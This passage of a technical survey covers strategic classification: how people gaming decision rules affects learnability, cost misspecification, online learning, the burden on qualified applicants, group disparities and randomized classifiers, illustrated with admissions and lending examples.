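For linear rules, D is d + 1, the same as without gaming, whenever the cost is a norm of the change and is the same for everyone. When rewards are equal, this follows from the result about raising the threshold, since each linear rule acts as another linear rule under gaming. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* proves that it also holds when rewards differ. D is lower if agents can move in some directions for free, because any rule that gives weight to such a direction accepts everyone.

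Rewards that differ across agents can still make a classifier harder to compute. Finding a linear rule that classifies every example correctly, when one exists, is easy without gaming but NP-hard with gaming and arbitrary rewards, even under a squared Euclidean cost. The problem stays easy under a common norm cost if every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified agent does, as when all rewards are equal.

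Letting costs differ between agents is worse, because it can make D infinite even with two features and equal rewards. The proof places one point on a circle for each possible way of sorting the agents into accepted and rejected. It then gives each agent a cost function that makes a point worth reaching only if the corresponding sorting accepts that agent. A straight line that cuts off just one of these points accepts exactly the agents for whom that point is worth reaching. Linear rules can therefore sort any number of agents in every possible way.

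### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

That proof relies on giving every agent a different cost function. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that learning can fail even when each agent has only one feature and all agents can move the same distance. The rules in this case aren't linear, and each accepts only scattered points.

In a version with three agents, each subset of {1, 2, 3} has a three-digit decimal code. The first digit after the decimal point is 1 if the subset contains 1, the second is 1 if it contains 2, and the third is 1 if it contains 3. The other digits are 0, so the code for {1, 3} is 0.101. The rule for a subset adds the code to each of its members and accepts only the resulting numbers, so the rule for {1, 3} accepts only 1.101 and 3.101.

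No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension without gaming is only 1. Classifying two agents in every possible way would require two rules that accept the first agent, one that also accepts the second and one that rejects it.

Now suppose that agents can move up to ⅓ and that three agents start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓. Under the rule for {1, 3}, the agents at 1⅓ and 3⅓ can reach the accepted points 1.101 and 3.101, but the agent at 2⅓ is more than ⅓ from both and is rejected. The other rules work the same way, so the class can label the three agents in all eight ways. The same construction works for any number of agents. A more elaborate one gives a single class whose VC dimension is 1 without gaming and infinite for every distance agents might be able to move.

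No lender would use such rules, and the paper gives a condition that excludes them. Fixed formulas must describe both the rules and the moves that are worth making for agents, using addition, multiplication, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons and ordinary logical terms, including "there exists". Each rule in the class is defined by the values of k parameters, where k is fixed. A linear rule meets this condition, with its d weights and its threshold as the parameters.

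With gaming, an agent is accepted if there exists a point that the rule accepts and that the agent is willing to move to. The language used to describe the original rules already includes "there exists", so it can also describe the rules after gaming, with the same k parameters. By a theorem from mathematical logic, the number of ways such rules can sort m agents grows no faster than a constant times mᵏ. For large m this is far below 2ᵐ, the number of possible ways to sort them, so the VC dimension is finite and the class stays learnable.

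The condition covers neural networks of a fixed design, decision trees of limited depth and all the usual distance costs. Costs may differ between agents if one formula determines them from the agents' original features. For example, linear rules remain learnable if the distance an agent can move equals one of its features, such as its savings. The condition excludes moves that follow an endlessly repeating pattern, such as a sine wave.

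In its most general form, the theorem guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough but gives no limit on that number. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* gives an explicit limit when the formulas use only polynomials and contain no "there exists" or "for all". The VC dimension after gaming is then at most proportional to k²d log S, where S measures the number and degree of the polynomials.

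## When the decision-maker has the cost function wrong or does not know it

Raising the threshold by the reach works only if the decision-maker knows the reach. The college's threshold of 12 is meant to admit exactly those who start with at least 10 points, which assumes that applicants have a cost of 0.5 per unit of change and so a reach of 2. If the cost is actually 1/3 per unit, the reach is 3, and the college wrongly accepts everyone who started between 9 and 10. If the cost is 1 per unit, the reach is 1, and the college wrongly rejects everyone who started between 10 and 11.

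If the decision-maker misjudges how far agents are willing to move their scores, the error affects only agents whose starting scores fall within a band as wide as the error. The harm therefore depends on how many agents start in that band.

### How bad a small error can be

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the band can contain an entire class of agents, however small the error in the cost. Suppose every qualified applicant starts on 10⅓ points and every unqualified one on 9⅔. To admit exactly the qualified applicants, a college needs a threshold between 11⅔ and 12⅓ if the reach is 2, and between 12⅔ and 13⅓ if the reach is 3, so no threshold works in both cases. A college that publishes 12 when the reach is 3 admits everyone, and one that publishes 13 when the reach is 2 admits nobody.

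The general construction works the same way. It starts from weights for which the two costs give different reaches, and places the two classes on parallel planes, where all points on a plane have the same score. The planes are closer together than the difference between the reaches. Each class fills its whole plane, so a rule with different weights would misclassify someone. The decision-maker can therefore adjust only the threshold.

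The theorem shows that for any two distance costs with different cost matrices, and any ε from 0 to ½, there is a population for which each cost has a perfect linear rule, but any rule that is perfect under the first cost misclassifies a share ε of agents under the second, and any rule that is perfect under the second misclassifies a share 1 − ε under the first. In the 1 − ε case, the printed theorem gives the second cost in both places. That must be a slip, since a rule can't be perfect and have an error rate of 1 − ε under the same cost, and the proof gives the correct version. In the college example, ε is the share of applicants who are qualified. If 10% are qualified, publishing 12 when the reach is 3 makes 90% of the decisions wrong.

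This is a worst case, with a population designed around the error. If the two possible reaches were 2 and 2.1, the classes would have to be less than a tenth of a point apart. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also consider a more natural population, in which the two classes are equally common and each follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. If the class averages are each a distance m from the best boundary, the standard deviation is σ, and the reach is wrong by e (with weights of length 1), the error rate rises by

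Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose unqualified applicants average 8 points and qualified ones 12, with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule misclassifies 2.3% of applicants. If the college misjudges the reach by 1 point, the error rate rises to 8.0%, but misjudging it by 0.1 adds only about 0.05 percentage points. Small errors do little harm here because the two classes are equally common at the best cutoff. Lowering the cutoff slightly admits a few more unqualified applicants, but also nearly as many more qualified ones.

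Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld interpret the result more pessimistically, as showing that a slightly wrong cost can be very harmful. The formula supports this when a small error in the cost causes a large error in the reach, which can happen if some feature costs very little to change. Suppose the cost is Euclidean but each mark has its own rate. If both rates are 0.5, mistaking the coursework rate for 0.49 changes the reach by only about 0.01 points. If the coursework rate is 0.1, mistaking it for 0.09 changes the reach from about 6.2 points to 6.9. In their examples with many features, the added error approaches 50 percentage points. An error in the reach larger than m puts most of one class on the wrong side of the boundary.

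The decision-maker can't avoid the problem by assuming that features are easy to change and setting a high threshold to be safe. A high threshold keeps out unqualified agents, but it also keeps out qualified agents who need to change their features to be accepted and wouldn't find such a large change worthwhile.

### Preparing for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the decision-maker list all the costs it considers plausible and choose the rule with the best worst-case result over that list, called a minimax rule. If the college knows only that the reach is between 2 and 3, it can publish a threshold of 12.5. The effective cutoff is then between 9.5 and 10.5, and with the bell-shaped classes the error rate is at most about 3.7%, compared with up to 8.0% for a threshold of 12 or 13. A minimax rule can also put less weight on a feature whose cost is especially uncertain,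 so that the reach varies less.

To find such a rule, their first algorithm minimizes the strategic hinge loss, with the penalty on the reach that makes it convex. It repeats two steps:

1. For the current rule, find the plausible cost that gives the highest loss. The cost affects the loss only through the reach, and the loss changes in straight-line pieces as the reach grows. It is therefore enough to check the two ends of the range and the points where the slope changes.
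2. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss under that cost.

After T repetitions, the gap between the rule's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many repetitions. A second algorithm, for data sets too large to process at once, has the same rate apart from logarithmic factors. For the usual norms, including the Euclidean one, this rate doesn't depend on the number of features.

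The guarantee limits the rule's error rate under every plausible cost, but the limit is based on the best worst-case hinge loss, which may be much higher than the best worst-case error rate. The guarantee also doesn't cover a true cost outside the range. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suspect that performance would get worse only gradually as the true cost moved away from the range, but they do not prove this. A wider range is more likely to include the true cost, but the rule must then work for more possible costs and will usually be less accurate.

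### Learning from one agent after another

A decision-maker who can change the rule over time can instead learn from how agents respond. In the online version of the problem, agents arrive one at a time. The decision-maker publishes a rule, the next agent responds to it, and the decision-maker learns the agent's true label and may revise the rule.

To measure success, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, use Stackelberg regret. Let ℓ(f, a) be the loss from publishing rule f and letting agent a respond to it. If the decision-maker publishes f₁, …, f_T to agents a₁, …, a_T, the regret is

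Σₜ ℓ(fₜ, aₜ) − min_f Σₜ ℓ(f, aₜ).

The second sum is the loss that the best single rule in hindsight would have had if the same agents had responded to it. This differs from testing the rule on the recorded features. Suppose the reach is 3 and the college publishes a threshold of 12. A qualified applicant who started on 10.5 and an unqualified one who started on 9.5 both present 12 points. Tested on those scores, a threshold of 13 would reject both. If the college had published 13, the qualified applicant would have moved to 13 and been admitted, and the unqualified one would have stayed on 9.5.

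The decision-maker wants regret to grow more slowly than the number of agents, so that average regret per agent shrinks to zero. If the agents come from a fixed distribution, the decision-maker's average loss then approaches that of a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Dong and colleagues allow each agent to have a different, unknown cost function, and the decision-maker never sees the agents' original features. To compensate, they make two assumptions about how agents behave. First, only unqualified agents respond to the classifier, as when spammers alter their messages and ordinary senders don't. Second, these agents maximize their score minus their cost instead of aiming only for acceptance, so their response changes smoothly with the classifier's weights.

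They prove that the decision-maker's loss is convex in the weights w if the cost is f(x' − x) for a function f that meets three conditions:

- f is positive for every change other than no change;
- f is convex;
- multiplying a change by any positive number t multiplies its cost by tʳ, for some fixed r greater than 1.

With a cost of half the squared Euclidean distance, for example, r is 2. The agent changes its features by exactly w, and its score becomes w·x + ‖w‖², which is convex in w. Since an unqualified agent's loss rises with its score, the loss is convex too. This argument would not work for qualified agents, whose loss falls as the score rises, so it matters that they do not move. The third condition rules out a cost proportional to distance. Under such a cost, an agent who wants the highest possible score either doesn't move or always gains by moving farther.

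When an agent doesn't respond strategically, the decision-maker can calculate which change to the weights would have lowered the loss. With strategic agents, it sees only the loss, so the algorithm shifts the published weights slightly in a random direction and estimates the slope of the loss from the result. If a fixed share of the agents are strategic, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of agents. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many agents.

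### The perceptron with strategic agents

*The Strategic Perceptron* keeps the standard model's agents, who want only to be accepted. The ordinary perceptron starts with all weights at zero and accepts agents who score at least zero. After wrongly rejecting an agent, it adds the agent's features to the weights, and after wrongly accepting one, it subtracts them. If some linear rule separates the two classes with a gap between them, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes.

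When agents respond strategically, the perceptron algorithm can go on making mistakes forever. Suppose each agent can move up to 0.5. Agents A at (−1, 0) and C at (−0.5, −1) are unqualified, and B at (0, −1) is qualified. A arrives first and the algorithm wrongly accepts it, then subtracts its features, which gives weights of (1, 0). The rule now accepts B without B having to move. C moves to (0, −1) and is wrongly accepted, so the algorithm subtracts those features and the weights become (1, 1). B is now about 0.71 from the boundary, too far to move, and the algorithm wrongly rejects it. Adding B's features returns the weights to (1, 0), and if B and C keep arriving in turn, the cycle never ends. Weights of (1, 0.5) would classify all three correctly, because B could reach the boundary and the others could not.

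The algorithm goes wrong because it receives the same point, (0, −1), from a qualified agent and an unqualified one. Ahmadi and colleagues raise the threshold by the reach and correct the features of any unqualified agent that is accepted with a score exactly at the threshold. The algorithm moves these features back by the full distance the agent could have moved before subtracting them. This may place the agent further back than it started, but the proof shows that the corrected point is still on the unqualified side of the true boundary.

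Let D be the largest distance of any agent's original features from the origin, m the distance from the true boundary to the nearest agent, and a the distance agents can move. If the true boundary passes through the origin, the new algorithm makes at most

((D + a)/m)²

mistakes, compared with (D/m)² for the ordinary perceptron without gaming. With D = 10, m = 1 and a = 2, the limits are 144 and 100.

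If the decision-maker doesn't know a, the algorithm finds it by repeatedly guessing and correcting. It soon detects a guess that is too high. If the college believes that the reach is 3, publishes 13 and sees an applicant on 10.5, then the true reach must be less than 2.5, because otherwise the applicant would have moved. If the guess is too low by more than half of m, the algorithm may make more mistakes than a good guess would allow, in which case it guesses higher. Each guess halves the remaining range, so the total number of mistakes is at most proportional to (D/m)² log(D/m). The constants are large, and in the example above the limit is 625 mistakes even with a correct guess of 2.

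The method also works if agents' distances differ by no more than half of m. It doesn't extend to per-feature costs with several unknown rates, because the decision-maker can't tell which feature an agent changed without knowing the rates. Shen and colleagues give a version for known costs based on other norms.

All this assumes that some linear rule separates the original features perfectly. Balcan and Beyhaghi allow a small share of agents to fall on the wrong side of the rule, but they assume that the cost is known and that the original features are spread evenly over a ball.

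### When each agent has a different limit

Poor students can't retake a test as often as rich ones, and a college can't observe how many retakes each student could afford. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023), each agent can change its features by up to a personal distance that the decision-maker doesn't know. The decision-maker has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which would classify every agent correctly even after agents change their features in response to it.

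The difficulty depends on what the decision-maker sees and when. If it sees each agent's original features before publishing a rule, as a teacher knows the class before setting a take-home exam, it can rank the remaining rules by how much the agent would have to change its features to be accepted, then publish the middle one. If that rule wrongly rejects the agent, so would every rule that requires at least as much change. If it wrongly accepts the agent, so would every rule that requires no more change. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half the remaining rules, so a decision-maker starting with 1,024 rules makes at most 10 mistakes.

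If the decision-maker sees the original features only after publishing, it may have to make 1,023. Imagine a central point with 1,024 points around it, each one unit from the center and two units from one another, and let each candidate rule accept exactly one outer point. An adversary who sees the published rule can then always cause a mistake:

- If the rule accepts nobody, the adversary sends a qualified agent from the center who can move one unit. Every candidate would have accepted this agent, so the mistake eliminates none of them.
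- If the rule accepts the center, the adversary sends an unqualified agent there who can't move. Every candidate would have rejected it, so again the decision-maker learns nothing.
- If the rule accepts an outer point, an unqualified agent there who can't move eliminates only the candidate that accepts that point.

Choosing rules at random doesn't remove this limit in general, although it can delay the mistakes. Learning is easier when agents come from a fixed distribution than when an adversary picks them. With a fixed distribution, if the decision-maker sees the original features after each decision, the number of agents it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rules. Shao and colleagues leave open how many it needs when it sees only the presented features, as a lender usually does.

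### Graphs in place of costs

Another line of work replaces the cost function with a manipulation graph. Each list of features is a point, and an arrow runs from x to x' if an agent at x can present x'. A cost function can be converted to a graph by drawing an arrow for each move that costs no more than the reward. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, credit the idea to Zhang and Conitzer. Lechner and Urner used manipulation graphs to study learning from a sample. They later worked with Ben-David on the case where agents' possible moves are unknown. According to Shao and colleagues, that later work uses a stricter loss, which counts a decision as correct only if it matches the true label and the agent had no reason to move.

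A graph can represent any pattern of possible moves and loses nothing needed to predict who gets in. But it leaves out the cost of each move, so we can't use it to work out the costs qualified agents bear, or which moves would become worthwhile if the reward rose. It also has no distances, so the method of ranking rules by how far an agent must go doesn't carry over. Shao and colleagues prove that if each agent's possible moves are unknown and can form any set, the number of mistakes can grow almost in proportion to the number of rules, even if the decision-maker sees the original features first.

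If the graph is known, the key quantity is its degree Δ, the largest number of other points that an agent can reach from one point. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that ordinary majority voting can fail at every step. In the example with the central point, most candidate rules reject any given point, so the majority rejects everyone. A qualified agent at the center then causes a mistake every time without eliminating any rule. Their remedy is to accept a point if at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. Each mistake then eliminates at least that share:

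- If the vote wrongly accepts an agent, every rule that accepts the presented features is wrong, because the agent could reach them.
- If it wrongly rejects an agent, the agent hasn't moved, and the vote rejects all of the at most Δ + 1 points available to it. Fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules accept each of these points, so more than 1/(Δ + 2) of them reject every one.

With |H| rules, this gives at most (Δ + 2) ln|H| mistakes if one of the rules is perfect. For 1,000 rules and a degree Δ of 12, the limit is 96 mistakes. The degree is 12 when students have two whole-number marks and can move up to 2 units. With ten marks, the degree is 4,540 and the guarantee is of little use.

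The decision-maker needn't know the graph exactly. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang give a similar guarantee for a graph that contains every real move and some impossible ones, although each impossible move may raise the degree. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) starts with a list of candidate graphs and runs a copy of its learning method for each. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), the decision-maker doesn't know the graph but sees each agent's features before and after the change, and uses these pairs to infer which moves are possible.

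A decision-maker can also choose a rule at random for each agent. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang found that the decision-maker should reveal the chosen rule before the agent responds. Regret can grow in proportion to the number of agents if they know only the probabilities, but it can grow more slowly if they see the rule.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives the best bound for a known graph when no rule is perfect. Its algorithm's expected regret is at most proportional to √(T log|H|), where T is the number of agents and |H| is the number of rules. This is the same rate as without gaming. The best earlier bound that depended on the number of rules only through its logarithm grew with T to the power ¾. For 10,000 agents and 1,000 rules, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 260 extra mistakes and the old one about 2,000.

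The algorithm uses every agent whose original features are known. A rejected agent hasn't moved, so the decision-maker can work out how every rule on its list would have classified that agent. To get the same information about other agents, the algorithm sometimes publishes a rule that accepts everyone, which gives nobody a reason to move. In the example, it would do so for about 2.6% of agents. Hutton and colleagues prove that achieving this rate requires the accept-everyone rule or some other rule from outside the list.

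They also show that when one of the rules is perfect, choosing at random helps only for a while. Let d be the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when agents do not game. Once there are more than about dΔ² agents, any learner's expected number of mistakes is at least proportional to dΔ in the worst case, whether or not it randomizes.

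### When a decision-maker can't experiment

These regret and mistake bounds all concern totals, so some of the published rules can still be very bad. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list several situations where this is unacceptable. Changing the rule repeatedly may be too costly or technically impossible, as in financial regulation, or unethical, as with tests in education, where a student rejected by an early version may not get another chance. A vaccination program in an epidemic needs good results at once, and in environmental conservation a single bad round could do great harm.

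The online methods also assume that the decision-maker learns the true label after each decision, even for agents it rejects. A lender doesn't normally learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and lending to everyone for a while to find out would be expensive. A decision-maker who can't experiment can still use the minimax approach, but has to decide which cost functions are plausible before seeing how anyone responds.

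## What the optimal threshold costs qualified applicants

So far, accuracy has been the only test of a good classifier. But a threshold raised to allow for gaming makes many qualified applicants pay for a place that would have been free if nobody gamed. Milli and colleagues measure this cost. For each truly qualified agent, they take the least that the agent would have to pay to be accepted. The average of these amounts is the social burden:

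B(f) = E[ min { c(x, x') : f(x') = 1 } | the agent is qualified ].

In the earlier example, the five applicants are at 1.0, 2.0, 3.2, 4.0 and 5.5, and the last three are qualified. Moving costs 1 per point, and the reward is 2. Raising the threshold from 3.2 to 5.2 increases accuracy from 80% to 100%, but it also increases the burden from 0 to about 1.07, more than half the reward, because the qualified applicants now incur costs of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.

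The threshold of 4.1 has a burden of only 0.33, but it is equally accurate only because nobody scores between 2.0 and 3.2. In a large population without such gaps, lowering the threshold would usually admit more applicants.

The social burden includes the cost of acceptance even for qualified agents who decide it isn't worth it. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, count only the costs that qualified agents actually incur, which they call the cost of strategy. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the threshold rises from 5.2 to 7.5, the applicants at 3.2 and 4.0 give up, so the total cost that qualified applicants incur falls from 3.2 to 2.0, while the social burden rises from 1.07 to 3.27. Milli and colleagues prefer the social burden because it doesn't depend on how agents respond, and they doubt that real people respond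 optimally.

### Why more accuracy means a higher burden

Milli and colleagues assume that the cost is outcome-monotonic, meaning that only moves to a higher likelihood of being qualified cost anything. They prove that any classifier that, after gaming, is more accurate than the rule that would be best without gaming also has a higher social burden. The proof sets the value of acceptance at 1.

1. As with separable costs, a threshold can replace any classifier without changing who gets in or what they pay. Here the threshold is on likelihood.
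2. If nobody gamed, the best threshold would be 0.5, which accepts everyone who is at least as likely to be qualified as not.
3. Once agents game, a threshold below 0.5 can't be more accurate than 0.5. Everyone who got in before still does, and any newcomers are more likely to be unqualified than qualified. A more accurate threshold must therefore be above 0.5.
4. A higher threshold never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone. If it changes the accuracy, some agents must have dropped out because their cost rose above 1. The proof assumes that every agent has some chance of being qualified, so the average cost for qualified agents rises too.

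The converse of the theorem is false, since moving the threshold from 4.1 to 5.2 for the five applicants raises the burden without improving accuracy. The proof also doesn't cover distance costs with several features, because the decision-maker can then change the weights as well as the threshold.

An example with a larger population shows how much the extra accuracy burdens qualified applicants. Suppose applicants' likelihoods of being qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raising the likelihood by 0.1 costs 0.4. If a place is worth 1, an applicant will raise their likelihood by up to 0.25 to get one.

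| Threshold | Lowest original likelihood that gets in | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 68.8% | 0.17 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 73.4% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 0.56 |
| 0.875 | 0.625 | 73.4% | 0.89 |

A decision-maker who ignores gaming sets the threshold at 0.5. The Stackelberg equilibrium is 0.75, the most accurate threshold given how agents respond. Any higher threshold is worse for both the decision-maker and the agents. Milli and colleagues argue that decision-makers should consider the whole interval between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas earlier work had covered almost only the endpoints.

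In this example, moving the threshold halfway to the optimum achieves three quarters of the gain in accuracy with about 40% of the added burden. The last part of the move adds more burden for each gain in accuracy because the applicants it excludes are almost as likely to be qualified as unqualified. Jagadeesan and colleagues later proved that the standard model leads to the highest burden among a class of models of agents' behavior.

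### The case for a high threshold

Accuracy can benefit applicants as well as the institution. When a college admits an unqualified applicant, it may have no place left for a qualified one, and a lender's bad loans use up money that it could have lent to others. In Milli and colleagues' disaster-aid example, the people who most need help may find it very hard to prove their need, so a high threshold would be cruel. But if a low threshold is easy to game, people who don't need help use up the aid. Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the two.

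False acceptances can also hurt the people accepted. A borrower who gets a loan and then defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. This is one reason the social burden leaves out the costs of unqualified agents.

Sometimes a decision-maker can reduce the burden by dropping a feature. Standardized tests can cost applicants hundreds of dollars, so a university might stop asking for scores that improve its decisions only slightly. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new classifier. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share how to game Amazon's book recommendations. A threshold set high enough on the first day to counter expert gaming would burden qualified applicants before many unqualified ones had learned to game it.

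### If neither side commits first

In a Nash equilibrium, unlike a Stackelberg equilibrium, neither side commits first, and neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The decision-maker therefore cannot improve on a Nash threshold by retraining on the features that agents present, which makes the threshold a stable classifier.

In the example with evenly spread likelihoods, a threshold of 0.7 passes this test. Applicants who start between 0.45 and 0.7 all move to 0.7, and 57.5% of them are qualified, so the decision-maker is right to accept them. Those who stay below 0.45 are more likely to be unqualified than qualified, so the decision-maker is right to reject them.

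A threshold of 0.55 fails because only 42.5% of the applicants who move to it are qualified. They started between 0.3 and 0.55, and the decision-maker would rather reject them all. Thresholds above 0.75 fail because some applicants with likelihoods above 0.5 don't find the move worthwhile, so the decision-maker sees their true features and would want to accept them.

The Nash thresholds here are those from 0.625 to 0.75. At 0.625, exactly half of the applicants who move are qualified, and the share rises with the threshold. At 0.75, the Stackelberg threshold, all the applicants who move started at 0.5 or above, so it is also a Nash threshold. Milli and colleagues prove that when the cost is continuous and outcome-monotonic and every likelihood occurs in the population, every threshold from a Nash threshold up to the Stackelberg threshold is also a Nash threshold. Every other Nash threshold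 has a lower burden than the Stackelberg threshold, which they count as a reason to prefer Nash equilibria.

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) had already preferred Nash equilibria for a different reason. A Stackelberg follower has full information about the classifier, but email providers and credit card companies don't publish full details of their defenses. The paper therefore considers the Stackelberg model too pessimistic for these cases and models both sides as moving simultaneously.

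However, they say that playing a Nash strategy is rational only if the equilibrium is unique, and Milli and colleagues usually find an interval of equilibria. Suppose applicants expect a threshold of 0.625 and the decision-maker uses 0.75. Everyone who started between 0.375 and 0.625 has moved to 0.625, some of them giving up almost as much as a place is worth to them, and the decision-maker rejects them all. Accuracy falls to 68.8%, no better than if the decision-maker had ignored gaming. Publishing the threshold would prevent this, but the decision-maker would then be committing first, and the most accurate threshold to publish is 0.75. A decision-maker can choose a lower Nash threshold for the applicants' sake, but the equilibrium doesn't force that choice.

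The order of moves can also depend on how quickly each side updates. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) describe ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then log back on. The drivers lead and the algorithm follows, because it updates faster than they do. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who updates much more slowly than the agents reaches the usual Stackelberg equilibrium, while one who updates much faster reaches the equilibrium where agents lead. For logistic regression, which predicts a probability, both sides prefer the agents to lead. But the agents in that case want the highest possible prediction, so the result doesn't carry over directly to people who only want to pass a threshold.

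### When one group starts further back

Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the burden on one group minus the burden on another. A gap can arise even if both groups pay the same prices. Suppose the three qualified applicants in a second group are just as able as those at 3.2, 4.0 and 5.5, but each scores half a point lower. The gap is 0.17 at a threshold of 3.2 and grows to 0.40 at 5.2, because raising the threshold costs more for people who were already below it.

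Such differences can come from features that mean different things in different groups. Grammatical errors on a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. Qualified non-native speakers then look less promising than equally qualified native speakers.

The general theorem requires that, at every likelihood level, a larger share of the second group's qualified members than of the first group's fall below that level. It also requires that raising the threshold add at least as much to the cost of an agent who starts lower as to the cost of one who starts higher, which is true of linear costs. The gap between the groups is then positive and grows with the threshold. A decision-maker who improves on the rule that ignores gaming does so by raising the threshold, which widens the gap.

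To test whether real scores fit this condition, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from the United States, on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a borrower as unqualified if a debt went unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically require a score of 58 for a prime-rate loan. Among people who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, in the pattern the theorem requires. The likelihood of repayment also rose with the score, so the score could stand in for it.

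Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount α and found that the gap grew with the threshold for every α they tried. The data support the claim about scores, but they don't show how large the gap is in practice, since nobody measured what it costs to raise a credit score. The gap grows faster with a higher α because of the assumption, which makes the gap equal to α times the difference between the two groups' average shortfalls in points.

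### When one group pays more

If the groups have the same features but every change costs one group κ times as much, that group's burden is κ times as high, and the social gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden. With κ = 3 and the five applicants' scores in each group, a threshold of 5.2 creates a burden of 3.2 for the group with higher costs and 1.07 for the other. Milli and colleagues consider it plausible that black borrowers have both disadvantages, since a persistent wage gap makes it harder for them to pay off debt by earning more.

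Unequal costs also cause errors. In the same example, the threshold must be above 4.0 to keep out the unqualified applicant at 2.0 who has the lower cost, but at most 3.87 to admit the qualified applicant at 3.2 who has the higher cost, so no single threshold classifies both correctly.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* proves that these errors differ between two groups with different costs. Call the group with lower costs A and the other B. The threshold that would be perfect for A is at least as high as the one that would be perfect for B, because A's members can raise their feature values further. A sensible decision-maker picks a threshold between the two, so the only errors are accepting unqualified people from A and rejecting qualified people from B. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan assume that the decision-maker knows both groups' costs but must use one rule for everybody,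 as anti-discrimination law often requires. They prove the same result for several features with linear costs.

The decision-maker's best threshold within this range depends on the applicants' costs. Suppose features are spread evenly, the groups are equally large, both kinds of error are equally bad, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. The best threshold then classifies group B perfectly if each further improvement costs less than the last, and group A perfectly if each costs more.

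### How a subsidy can hurt the people it is for

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan show that paying part of group B's costs as a remedy can leave both groups worse off, because the decision-maker may respond by raising the threshold.

In the paper's main example, the groups are equally large and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of A are qualified from 0.4 and members of B from 0.3. Raising a score from x to y costs 8(√y − √x) + (y − x) in A and 12(√y − √x) in B, and acceptance is worth 1. Without a subsidy, the best threshold is about 0.398. It classifies everyone in B correctly but accepts unqualified members of A whose initial scores are 0.272 or above.

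With a subsidy, the decision-maker covers about 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold to about 0.546. It then classifies A perfectly but rejects qualified members of B who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Wrong decisions fall from 6.4% to 2.4% overall, and the decision-maker is better off, but nobody in either group is. For example, a member of B who starts at 0.35 still gets in but bears a cost of 0.99 after the subsidy, up from 0.47 without it.

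Subsidies don't always have this effect. The harm comes from the higher threshold, so a decision-maker can avoid it by keeping the threshold it used before the subsidy. In another of their examples, both groups and the decision-maker would prefer a world where nobody could change their features. Raising a score by one unit has a cost of 3 for one group and 4 for the other, and the decision-maker sets the threshold so that it makes the same number of errors in each group. Gaming raises that threshold from 0.35 to 0.64 and the error rate from 5% to about 9%. Both groups are worse off on average, and the subsidy makes both even worse off.

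### Accepting some applicants at random

At all these thresholds, a small rise in the score takes an applicant from certain rejection to certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg make the change gradual by assigning each score a published probability of acceptance. Applicants know these probabilities when they choose their features, but not the result of the draw.

Suppose half of a population has a feature of 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has a feature of 2 and is qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs half the value of acceptance, and no higher feature exists. Any fixed rule then accepts everyone or no one, so it is right half the time. If the decision-maker instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, moving from 1 to 2 raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5. This gain doesn't exceed the cost, so nobody moves, and 75% of the decisions are right.

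The accuracy gain here depends on the upper limit on the feature. Without that limit, a high enough threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. Randomization can also improve accuracy when the cost jumps or when some moves are free. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best randomized classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one, and is more accurate under certain conditions.

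Randomization can reduce costs even where it doesn't improve accuracy. For the five applicants, moving one point costs half the value of a place, so nobody has a reason to move if the probability of acceptance rises by no more than 0.5 per point. The decision-maker can reject the applicants at 1.0 and 2.0, accept the one at 3.2 with probability 0.6, and always accept the other two. Nobody moves, so nobody incurs a cost, and on average 92% of the decisions are right. The applicant at 3.2 has a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected but still does better than under a threshold of 5.2, where getting in costs as much as the place is worth.

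Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the cost of strategy, with acceptance worth 1. They prove that, for a single feature, some classifier with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to move. They assume that moving to less qualified features is free and that a detour never costs less than going directly. Start with any classifier f, and replace each agent's probability of acceptance with

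g(x) = max over y of { f(y) − c(x, y) },

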